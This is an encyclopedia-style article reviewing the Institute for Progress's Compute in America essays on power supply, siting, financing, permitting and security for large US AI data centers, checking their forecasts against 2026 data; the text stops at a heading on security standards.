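# Compute in America: the Institute for Progress series on building US AI infrastructure

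## The three essays and their forecast of a power shortage

Compute in America is a series of three essays on how the United States could build the data centers that future artificial intelligence (AI) will need. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published them between June 2024 and February 2025. "Compute" means the computation used to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. Compute in America forecasts that by 2030 the largest groups of computers for training AI will each need about five gigawatts (GW) of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and that the American power system is not on course to supply it. It proposes that the federal government speed up construction in designated "Special Compute Zones" and demand strong security from the companies in return.

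Brian Potter wrote the first essay, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (20 June 2024). He had already written for IFP about transmission lines and the cost of nuclear plants. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (23 October 2024) and *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook* (3 February 2025). Fist directs IFP's work on emerging technology and, according to his IFP profile, worked in machine learning engineering and at an AI hardware company before moving into policy. Datta is a director at IFP and a managing director at Employ America, another policy organisation, according to ChinaTalk's *Energy* interview with the two.

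IFP set three goals in its overview of the series, *Compute in America* (2024): build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, use next-generation energy technologies to do it, and speed up work on technology to protect AI models from theft. In a later talk, Datta described the series as a playbook for building secure five-gigawatt clusters in the United States within three to five years.

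### What a data center is, and why power limits it

A large data center holds tens of thousands of computers, stacked in racks. Transformers and switchgear bring in electricity, all of which eventually turns into heat that fans, chillers and water loops remove. One server draws a few hundred watts, less than a hair dryer, but a large site draws 100 megawatts (MW) or more, about as much as 75,000 homes.

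AI increases the power each rack uses. By Potter's figures, an ordinary rack uses 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW), a rack of Nvidia's H100 chips more than 40 kW, and a rack of the later GB200 system 120 kW. Conventional air cooling can handle only about 20 to 30 kW per rack, or perhaps 50 kW with extra equipment. Many existing buildings therefore cannot house the new machines, and developers have to construct new buildings with liquid cooling.

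A developer can finish a data center in one or two years, but supplying its power takes longer. Utilities treat power lines and plants as investments that last for decades, and they hesitate to build them for a customer who may leave sooner. Potter found that the strain was already visible in 2024: Singapore had stopped new construction for three years, Dublin had a moratorium until 2028, and a county in northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had turned down an application for the first time because of worries about power.

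Potter also considered the sceptics' argument that efficiency gains would absorb the growth, as they had before. US data centers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2007, then stayed flat for ten years while world internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Much of that saving came from cutting overhead. In 2007 the average large data center used 1.5 watts for cooling and other equipment for every watt that reached a computer. The best now use about 0.1, so there is little left to save there. The compute behind leading models was also growing four- to sevenfold every year, whereas internet traffic had taken a decade to grow more than twentyfold. Potter expected an outcome between flat demand and the most alarming projections.

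Fist and Datta give four reasons for this construction to happen in the United States. Firms with the largest clusters stand to capture much of the money in advanced AI. The government can more easily oversee how developers train powerful models, and who uses them, when the work happens on its own territory. Spies should find it harder to steal models from sites that US intelligence agencies can help defend. The fourth reason, which Fist and Datta add in the third essay, matters more to companies than to the government: a site abroad may lose its supply of chips whenever the US government tightens its export controls. The economic reason looks the weakest because, unlike the other three, it doesn't depend on location. An American firm can own a cluster in Malaysia and still collect the profits.

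### From fivefold growth to five gigawatts

Fist and Datta base their cluster forecast on growth in the compute that goes into the most demanding models, which they expect to continue at about fivefold a year until 2030, as it had for some 15 years. Part of this growth comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, and the rest comes from bigger budgets. Text could run short, because a leading model of 2030 would need around 400 trillion words and the public stock may reach only 375 trillion, but developers can also train on images, video and material that other models generate.

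A developer can get more compute from the same cluster, a group of linked computers working on one task, by running it for longer or keeping it busier. OpenAI did both between its models GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute but only needed a cluster with six times the processing speed, because OpenAI trained it for 95 days instead of 15 and got 33% of the chips' peak performance instead of 20%.

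Higher utilisation and longer training runs can provide only limited further gains. Perfect utilisation, which is close to impossible, would yield another factor of 2.5. Training time is limited to about 14 months, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. Going from GPT-4's 95 days to 14 months gives a factor of 4.4. Together, the two allow at most an 11-fold increase in training compute without larger clusters. At fivefold annual growth, that lasts log 11 / log 5 ≈ 1.5 years, after which the clusters themselves have to grow.

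In October 2024 the largest clusters under construction had around 100,000 accelerators, or specialised AI chips. Fist and Datta looked at companies' plans, above all a supercomputer of up to 5 GW that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted by 2028. They concluded that the largest clusters of 2030 would have about a million accelerators and draw about 5 GW, probably spread over several campuses.

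The argument that clusters must grow is sound, but the two figures for 2030, a million accelerators and 5 GW, do not fit together well. They imply 5 kW per accelerator, yet in the appendix to the same essay Fist and Datta assume about 1.3 kW for each GPU (the kind of accelerator Nvidia sells), including cooling. At that rate, a million GPUs need 1.3 GW. Either the accelerators of 2030 draw several times as much power as those of 2024, or a 5 GW cluster holds several million of them. The growth rate is also at the upper end of the range in its source, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI that estimated four- to fivefold growth a year. Over six years, fourfold annual growth produces about a quarter as much compute as fivefold growth.

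### 130 gigawatts against 30

Companies also need data centers for inference, which means running finished models for users. To estimate the total, Fist and Datta counted chips, with these inputs:

- Manufacturers shipped 4.8 million accelerators in 2023, of which about one million were Google's own TPUs.
- Shipments grow 50% a year, the rate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, had forecast.
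- A quarter of all accelerators retire each year.
- A GPU with its share of the server draws 1.02 kW on average and a TPU 0.28 kW. Cooling and other overheads add 30%.

"Compute in America" forecasts that AI's demand for power worldwide will grow by 130 GW between 2024 and 2030. It compares this with 30 GW of growth in US generation, much of it solar and wind, and concludes that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad.

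Fist and Datta's figure of 40 million shipments in 2030 is wrong. Shipments of 4.8 million growing 50% a year for seven years would reach 4.8 × 1.5⁷ ≈ 82 million, while 40 million would fit growth of about 35%. The error does not seem to affect the headline forecast. Calculating year by year from the inputs, and retiring a quarter of the stock at the end of each year, gives about 123 million accelerators in service in 2030 and 128 GW of added demand, very near the published figure. The forecast depends heavily on TSMC's growth rate, since the same calculation with 35% growth gives only about 65 GW.

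Fist and Datta list four other estimates alongside their own, including two from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, and one from the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Method | Added global demand | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 130 GW | 2024–2030 |
| Chip count, overheads falling from 30% to 5% | 105 GW | 2024–2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | 90 GW | 2024–2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, overheads falling from 30% to 5% | 78 GW | 2024–2028 |
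| Goldman Sachs | 20 GW | 2024–2030 |

The SemiAnalysis rows look lower only because they stop two years earlier. By 2028 the chip count gives about 50 GW, so SemiAnalysis was in fact expecting faster growth. Goldman Sachs is the real outlier. (Fist and Datta put the range at 60% to 330% of US growth, which is another small mismatch: 130 is 433% of 30.)

The 30 GW figure is the weaker half of the comparison. It comes from the US Energy Information Administration's outlook for 2021, which predates the AI boom. Anthropic, the AI developer, pointed out in July 2025 that US electricity demand had grown less than 1% a year for two decades, and utilities that expect flat demand plan few new plants. So 30 GW is roughly what the country would have built without AI, and it is a poor guide to what the country could build for customers who want power quickly and have the money to pay for it.

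### The case for power around the clock

Much of the new American capacity is solar and wind, and Fist and Datta count most of it as unsuitable. AI data centers, they argue, need firm power, meaning electricity that is available at all hours whatever the weather. They support this with a cost comparison in the third essay. An H100 draws 700 watts at its peak. Assume that it runs at 80% of that, that overheads multiply the draw by 1.25, and that electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

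0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552 a year

Building a data center costs about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity adds 5% to that yearly cost. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the yearly total by less than 5%, while leaving the chip idle a fifth of the time would waste $2,250 a year.

The 5% is somewhat low because the calculation includes only the chip, not the rest of the server. At the second essay's figure of 1.3 kW, electricity costs about $1,045 a year, or 9%. A separate estimate gives a similar share. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a 5 GW site at roughly $150 billion, or $30 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is $7.5 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with about $790 million a year for electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

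Whether the figure is 5% or 10%, the owner wants the machines running, but where the electricity comes from is a separate question. Fist and Datta's summary says that the buildout will require large-scale firm generation, but in the body of the third essay they allow that "sufficient battery storage" would also work. By the same calculation, a few hours of downtime a year cost almost nothing, which matters for the dispute over the grid below.

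### The forecast in late 2026

Two years after the second essay, no site is near 5 GW, though the largest are growing fast enough to reach that before 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW in November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling adds a fifth or more. Epoch estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

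The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued, a site would pass 5 GW in the autumn of 2028. Construction is behind that trend. The largest project that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028, compared with about 3.6 GW if the trend held.

Larger sites are planned but are at an earlier stage. OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026). SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Epoch ranks only projects where construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, and its list includes no 6 GW or 10 GW site. Fist and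 Datta also allowed a cluster to span several campuses, so looking only at single sites is a stricter test than the one they proposed.

The million-accelerator mark arrived much sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in July. The site needs far fewer than 1.1 million chips, because newer chips each do the work of several H100s. But Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI as a whole was on track to have 1.44 million GPUs running by the end of the year. A company can evidently assemble a million accelerators' worth of computing power with about one gigawatt, as the figure of 1.3 kW per accelerator in Fist and Datta's appendix implied.

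Other forecasters have come close to the essays' 5 GW. According to a summary in Modern Power Systems, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecast that a leading training run would need more than 4 GW by 2030 and that US AI capacity would rise from about 5 GW to perhaps more than 50 GW. Epoch's study of trends in AI supercomputers projected that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW if past growth continued.

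Total demand is ahead of the path to 130 GW of growth by 2030. Fist and Datta started from around 10 GW in 2024, so that growth works out to about 55% a year and a world total of about 17 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that date was about 30 GW. Epoch measures capacity, while Fist and Datta estimate average use, but that difference explains only part of the gap.

American supply has grown faster than the essay's 30 GW would suggest, at least in Texas. According to Works in Progress, peak solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. That increase of about 26 GW is nearly as much as Fist and Datta expected the whole country to add in six years, though it is midday output and worth far less than 26 GW of firm power.

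The prediction that most new capacity would have to go abroad has so far been wrong. Since August 2024, every site to have had the most computing power of any that Epoch tracks has been in the United States, and so are the four that Epoch expected to take the lead next. American firms also build or rent sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal, and OpenAI is due to use one in the United Arab Emirates that Epoch expects to match the computing power of two million H100s by 2028. Epoch's coverage leans towards American sites, but it would be unlikely to miss an overseas project of record size.

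### Whether power is the bottleneck

In 2024 and 2025 IFP's view of the grid was the common one. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid could choke the industry's growth, and quoted a visitor to China's AI hubs who found that people there took electricity for granted. In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI disagreed, arguing in their newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

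Considerable evidence supports them. If electricity is 5% to 10% of the cost, a company can pay double for it, or buy its own turbines and batteries, without adding much to the total. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the average new transmission line takes ten. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for them still exceeded supply in November 2026.

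Epoch goes further in its analysis of a hypothetical national AI project. Expanding the sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW each would take only about 2% of Texas's electricity generation and about 6% of Pennsylvania's, and chips would run short before energy did. But in this scenario, the government requisitions power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give certain orders priority and which Fist and Datta also want to use. The scenario supports their belief that Washington could solve the problem, but it is much less relevant to a private company waiting for a grid connection.

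The more serious challenge to the forecast is that existing power plants have spare capacity. Coal plants and the more efficient gas plants ran at only 50% to 55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. Grid planners still turn large customers away because the grid must be able to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year. A data center that cut its use in those few hours would need little new generation. Norris and colleagues estimated that the US grid could take 76 to 126 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% to 1% of their annual energy during such hours. The upper figure nearly equals IFP's forecast for the entire world.

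*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports experiments in which AI clusters lowered their power use on demand while keeping production work running. The cost looks trivial. Giving up 0.25% of the year is equivalent to 22 hours at a standstill, which wastes about $28 of an H100's $11,250. Any company would accept that loss to connect to the grid a year earlier. Fist and Datta's claim that AI data centers must run around the clock is too strong by their own arithmetic.

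The best reply is *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026), which models the US grid hour by hour in 16 regions, with power plants frozen at 2024 levels and 10 to 150 GW of new load added. The grid could serve up to 10 GW without cuts. At 50 GW, the new customers lost less than 0.1% of their annual energy, in at most 20 hours of the year, which agrees with Norris and colleagues. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the data centers had to shed more than 90% of their load in at least one hour. One operating AI data center has demonstrated a 25% cut for three hours. Cutting nearly all load means shutting down or switching to on-site generators or batteries that can carry the full load, and those come from the same overstretched suppliers that are slowing new power plants.

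The other difficulty is that Johnson and colleagues placed the new load wherever the grid had the most room, which developers do not do. EPRI, where two of the three researchers work, expects data centers to add 49 GW of peak demand in the United States between 2024 and 2030. About 13 GW of that would be in the region that includes Virginia, where the model would put less than 4 GW. Without new plants, data centers there would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. In *To Defer or To Shift?*, Chen and Zheng (2026) use a different model and reach a compatible result. They find that flexible AI load lowers the grid's costs by 3% to 21%, depending on its location, and does not always reduce the number of power plants needed.

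The national total was probably the wrong thing to worry about. The grid has room for something like the growth that EPRI expects by 2030, if developers build where there is spare capacity and can stop drawing power from the grid for a few hours a year. Companies have trouble getting a gigawatt in one place soon. According to Morales, SpaceXAI is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its GPUs fully online, which suggests that the chips there arrived before the electricity did. Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades in Arizona, and that gas turbines may have to supply power until the grid can. Fist and Datta had judged in 2024 that the most workable route was to generate power on site, "behind the meter", and skip the queue for a grid connection.

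## How Special Compute Zones would be sited, powered and permitted

A developer who generates power on site still needs land, turbines, money and permits for the equivalent of several large power plants. In their February 2025 playbook for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta propose that the federal government help with all of these in Special Compute Zones, in return for strong security. Each cluster would draw at least 5 GW, and the zones would eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts nationwide.

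### Where the zones would go

A zone can be remote because training does not need to happen near customers. People who send requests to a finished model notice delays, so companies tend to put inference sites close to the main fibre-optic routes. A training run occupies a whole cluster for months and makes little use of the internet. Fist and Datta expect developers to split their compute about evenly between training and inference, so the zones would serve only part of the demand.

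In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist adds that concentrating on a few areas means fewer parties have to agree and lets several projects share the cost of electrical infrastructure.

The sites of retiring coal plants are obvious candidates. Owners plan to close 74 plants, with 35 GW of capacity, by the end of 2029. The plants average about 470 MW each, less than a tenth of what one 5 GW cluster would need, so their sites are valuable mainly for the transmission lines, which a new plant could use. Nuclear sites also have transmission lines, as well as wide safety buffers of empty land. Fist and Datta's example is Hanford in Washington State, where the government once made plutonium for weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) leases part of Hanford to a group of utilities that runs a reactor there, and Amazon is paying the group to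 study building 320 MW of small reactors, reportedly nearby.

Much of the best underground heat in the West lies beneath federal land. The Bureau of Land Management can lease about 245 million acres for geothermal power. The 51 plants operating on its land in 2024 had a combined capacity of 2.6 GW, about half of what one zone would need.

Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, doubts that any site can do without the grid. He told ChinaTalk that developers were unlikely to find 3 to 5 GW of power in one place in the short term, and that most zones would need at least some new transmission, perhaps dozens of miles.

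To choose sites, agencies would list suitable federal land, old energy infrastructure that new plants could reuse, and land already disturbed by construction, which can qualify for quicker environmental review. They would also study whether the government could buy or condemn land under the Atomic Energy Act. That power must serve the purposes of the act, so it suits a reactor much better than a gas plant. An "AI data center czar" would run the review and coordinate the agencies and companies. Fist and Datta want someone who has worked in the executive branch, energy and private business. They do not suggest letting the czar issue other agencies' permits, so the post would depend heavily on the president's backing.

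### Gas now, geothermal and nuclear later

| Source | Build time | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | As little as 3 years | Turbine shortages, emissions, losing the customer before the plant pays off |
| Enhanced geothermal | First 33 MW unit opened in September 2026 | No gigawatt-scale plant yet, unknown lifetime costs |
| Small modular reactors | 9 years in China and 11 in Russia for the first projects | First-of-a-kind costs, licensing, fuel supply |
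| Large reactors | 5 to 7 years in China, more than 14 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia | Delays and overruns (Vogtle was $17 billion over budget) |

Combined-cycle gas plants use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. The technology is mature, but turbines are scarce. Fist and Datta write that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Their evidence is fairly thin, chiefly a social media post and interviews with two industry experts, and later in the same essay they write only that the company "could" sell out. The chief executive of Siemens had also warned of a shortage of turbine blades. Developers can avoid the wait by using smaller turbines, though these are less efficient. The AI company xAI opened a data center in Tennessee with about 14 of them.

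A gas plant also takes 9 to 20 years to pay for itself, while AI chips last about four. Each time the chips' owner replaces them, it can install the new ones where power is cheaper and leave the plant without a customer.

Datta is most enthusiastic about enhanced geothermal. Conventional geothermal plants need a natural underground reservoir of hot water. With the enhanced method, developers drill into hot rock, fracture it and pump water through the cracks. One set of three wells, with one taking cold water down and two bringing hot water up, should yield about 10 MW:

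5,000 MW ÷ 10 MW = 500 sets, and 500 × 3 = 1,500 wells

American drillers could easily manage that. Over five years, companies drilled enough oil and gas wells in five shale regions to have supported more than 130 GW by the same conversion. That figure implies about 39,000 wells. Around 61% of oil and gas workers already have the skills needed.

The calculation leaves out everything above ground. On 30 September 2026, Fervo Energy, the leading developer, began commercial operation of a 33 MW unit, the first at its Cape Station in Utah. A 5 GW zone would need about 150 such units, each with its own turbines, cooling equipment and transformers.

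Cape Station is still a big advance on Fervo's 3.5 MW pilot in Nevada, and it started earlier than Della Rocca expected. He had thought enhanced geothermal projects would realistically start after 2028. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, reports that two more units of the same size should follow by January 2027. He also cites government data showing that the unit generated 726 megawatt-hours (MWh) in September, equal to 22 hours at full power, though it only connected to the grid on the 24th. Barnard considers competitive lifetime costs unproven, and Patel (2026), in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, also sees technical, economic and operational problems to solve before the technology can scale. Fervo has contracts for 900 MW at the site, which is less than a fifth of the power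 one zone would need.

Reactors will take longer. Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce up to about 300 MW and are meant to be made in a factory and installed on site, but the first Chinese and Russian SMRs saved no time. Many newer designs need a type of enriched uranium that no American supplier sold commercially in early 2025. Suppliers hesitate to expand without orders, which customers hesitate to place until there are suppliers. Fist and Datta judged in 2024 that a large reactor started immediately would open around 2030 at best. A zone that opens this decade will run mostly on gas, perhaps with solar panels and batteries.

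### Paying for the first plants

A company with a new kind of power plant needs investors to own part of it, lenders to supply most of the money, and a customer for the electricity. They can all estimate ordinary risks, but nobody can estimate how long regulators will take to review a new reactor design, or what the first one will cost. Fist and Datta call this burden the "cost of uncertainty". Investors either demand very high returns to bear it or stay away.

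Technology companies have mostly supported power projects through power purchase agreements (PPAs), in which a buyer promises to pay a set price for electricity over a number of years. This works for the restart of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the technology is proven and Microsoft will pay above the market price for 20 years. But because a PPA buyer pays only for electricity the plant delivers, the developer of a first-of-a-kind plant still has to raise the money for construction and cover any cost overruns.

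Fist and Datta's main example is NuScale, the first company to win US approval for an SMR design, which planned to build six reactors for a group of utilities in Utah. By their account, the original agreement covered 26% of the output at $59 per MWh. Material prices and interest rates rose, and NuScale asked for a new agreement covering 80% at $89. The utilities declined and the project collapsed, despite a federal commitment of $1.4 billion. (The essay prints both prices per kilowatt-hour, which would make them a thousand times too high.)

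The failure may have had more to do with the customers than with PPAs. At $89 per MWh, or 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would have cost almost exactly the 9 cents that Fist and Datta assume data centers already pay. Utilities with household customers had good reason to refuse a 50% increase, but an AI company could have afforded it because electricity is a small share of its costs. The risk of further increases, or of the plant never opening, might still have deterred it.

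It is less clear that such companies need public money. In a May 2025 talk, Datta argued that paying for power plants up front would "blow their costs up", but that depends on the plant. Vogtle's two new reactors cost roughly $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16 billion per gigawatt, about half of Asterisk's estimate for an entire data center. Gas plants cost far less per gigawatt.

Private investors have since provided some funding. Amazon invested $500 million in X-energy, an SMR developer, and Fervo sold shares to the public in May 2026. But Fervo had been running its pilot since 2023, so its success is weak evidence that investors would back an untried reactor.

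Fist and Datta want DOE to bear part of the uncertainty by backing loans. They favour the Section 1706 program, which could guarantee up to $250 billion of loans to refit or replace old energy infrastructure, such as coal plants. Fossil-fuel projects originally had to reduce or capture emissions to qualify. In the budget law of July 2025, Congress rewrote the program as "energy dominance financing", extended it to September 2028 and dropped the emissions condition. The change makes it easier to finance gas plants in a zone and gives developers less reason to choose anything cleaner. The same law kept tax credits for new nuclear and geothermal plants but ended those for wind and solar early. Datta had warned that losing the credits could stop tens of gigawatts of planned generation from being built.

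Federal loans also tend to arrive after the riskiest stage. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, including loans, before taking them. For a new reactor, that study depends in practice on approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, licensing and early orders for parts before it receives any loan money, and it loses what it has spent if the project fails.

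The proposed remedy is a set of new categorical exclusions, which let an agency skip the longer reviews for classes of action it has found to have little environmental effect. According to a 2014 government audit that Fist and Datta cite, DOE usually handled exclusions in a day or two, whereas full environmental impact statements took federal agencies 4.6 years on average. DOE would exclude design work, site surveys and purchases of materials, then release each loan in stages as the project met its milestones. This is the most convincing item in the package, because paying for engineering drawings does not harm habitat, and the agriculture and interior departments already have exclusions for routine financing. But taxpayers would share the loss on plants that are never finished.

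### The Defense Production Act and its limits

Fist and Datta propose using the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, to obtain equipment and speed up permits. Congress has since broadened the law's definition of national defense and designated energy as strategic and critical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Fist and Datta argue that AI data centers qualify because the armed forces will rely on models that private companies train in them.

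Under Title I of the act, which covers priority orders, a supplier would have to fill a "rated order" for a gas turbine, a transformer or the special steel used in transformers before serving other customers. In early 2025, Della Rocca put the wait for transformers at two and a half to three years. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes Title I as covering federal contracts, so a private developer would probably need an agency to sponsor its order.

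Priority orders do not by themselves increase production, so while the factories are full, each turbine sent to a zone makes a utility or another data center wait longer. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked what would stop a president from giving all the turbines to a friend who builds data centers. Datta replied that Congress could add safeguards when it renewed the law.

Title III could expand production because, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it lets the president offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments, and buy equity. But the sums are small for this purpose. Congress put at least $4.4 billion into the DPA fund between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, about a quarter of Vogtle's cost overrun.

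Fist and Datta are more interested in the president's power to use Title III of the DPA "without regard to the limitations of existing law". They think this phrase could let agencies shorten or waive NEPA reviews and perhaps override state and local zoning. They concede that DPA projects have needed NEPA reviews so far and that federal regulations require them. The statute uses the phrase to describe how the president may make loans and purchases, so a court could easily decide that it lifts only the usual rules on lending and procurement, not environmental law.

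They also list several national-security exemptions. The secretary of defense can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act by finding that national security requires it. Two other tools came from the White House Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations. One let agencies use a quicker substitute for normal review in emergencies, as the military did during the Gulf War, and the other let them keep classified reviews secret. The council began rescinding those regulations within weeks of the essay's publication. Datta pointed out then that each agency's own NEPA rules remained in force, but most of the large permitting agencies rewrote theirs that summer. A developer who wants emergency treatment now has to rely on the relevant agency's procedures.

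*Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the court precedent the series cites for leniency, is a poor fit. The case concerned a site where the Navy would neither confirm nor deny storing nuclear weapons, whereas a company that announces its data center to investors has no comparable secret.

Della Rocca's practical objection to all of this is that opponents can sue over a missing or faulty review and ask a judge to stop work while the case continues, and that they have more to attack when the government relies on an aggressive reading of the law. Datta also describes how litigation delayed the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest, which had its first local and federal approvals by 2020 but wasn't completed until 2024.

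The Supreme Court has since made the ordinary route of NEPA review legally safer. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the justices told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of NEPA reviews. They also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that the railway might encourage. An agency that does a reasonable review now has strong protection in court. If it used the DPA to skip the review, it would lose that protection and have to defend an untested theory about the DPA.

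The DPA has also become less dependable. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but let it lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it only to January 2026 and later to 30 September. A House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would renew it for five years but set a one-year limit on using Title I to control the civilian distribution of a material. If that limit applied to turbines, the controls would expire long before most of the turbines left the factory.

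Datta had hoped that renewing the Defense Production Act would bring the parties together on AI infrastructure. Republicans had objected to President Biden's use of the act for heat pumps. By October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the act's funds were going to projects that Republicans supported, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) accuses administrations of both parties of using the act to subsidise industries they favour.

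All of these tools need officials to run them. *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* (Bonner, Putney and Efron, 2026) found that six civilian agencies lost 20% to 30% of their permitting staff between January 2025 and March 2026, depending on the agency and job. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the Pentagon's DPA offices as often understaffed and short of the expertise to judge projects. That leaves fewer people to write the new exclusions, review the loans and defend the results in court.

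### Local opposition

Zones on federal land could avoid local opposition to data centers, which has become much more serious since 2025. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

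Developers on federal sites can bypass many state and local land-use permits, Della Rocca told ChinaTalk. But NEPA automatically applies there, while a project on private land with no federal money or permits can avoid it. A developer in a county willing to approve the project may therefore be better off on private land.

Federal ownership helps much less beyond the site boundary. A transmission line needs approval from every jurisdiction it crosses, and one proposed line from Kansas to Indiana needs the consent of 1,700 landowners. States also regulate utilities, and some require companies that generate their own power to register as utilities. Building on federal land doesn't settle who pays, either. When Amazon arranged to take power directly from a nuclear plant, opponents brought a legal challenge, arguing that the deal would raise costs for other customers. On-site gas turbines could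 reduce the need for new lines, but they would bring exhaust closer to the neighbours. That is a good reason to put zones in sparsely populated areas, although much of the federal land in the West is short of water.

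## Protecting models and chips through security conditions and export controls

In return for faster permits and public finance, companies in a Special Compute Zone would have to protect their models from foreign governments. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it with a fairly modest investment, so a thief could get much of what a 5 GW site produces without building one.

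### Why companies protect their models too little

In the third essay for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta describe a market failure in which AI companies spend less on security than the public would want. Because AI companies are racing one another, a company that spends money and engineers' time on keeping out state hackers falls behind rivals that do not. If someone steals a model, the company loses some revenue, but the whole country bears the harm if the model is used in cyberattacks or a foreign military program.

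The second essay lists past attacks. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of how OpenAI's technology worked from its internal messaging system. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a Chinese group had sent phishing emails to its staff, and US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese firms. People with early access also leaked at least two models that the developers had meant to release. None of these is a clear case of a foreign state stealing a closed model's weights, so the argument depends on how valuable such a theft would be in future.

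Under the proposal, companies would pay for security in order to get something they want more, which is speed. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over the site's life. If the cost grows in proportion to size, opening a 5 GW site a year earlier is worth

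50 × $550 million = $27.5 billion

That gain would pay for a lot of security, provided the security work can be done quickly. By the same estimate, a three-month delay costs $178 million per 100 MW, about a third of the gain.

The offer is much less attractive to companies that can already build quickly. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Such a developer could stay outside the zones and avoid the security costs. Its rivals inside the zones would then again face the race that Fist and Datta describe.

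The federal government has attached security conditions to funding before. Companies that take CHIPS and Science Act subsidies for chip factories must promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia, and must show how they will protect sensitive processes and research. The Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the terms. Federal grants for grid resilience call for projects to follow cybersecurity standards, and a 2009 smart grid program required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. These precedents make such conditions look legally ordinary, but a written plan falls far short of keeping out a foreign state's best hackers. Once a data center is running, its permit is also harder to revoke than a grant is to reclaim.

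### The SL4 target and the existing standards

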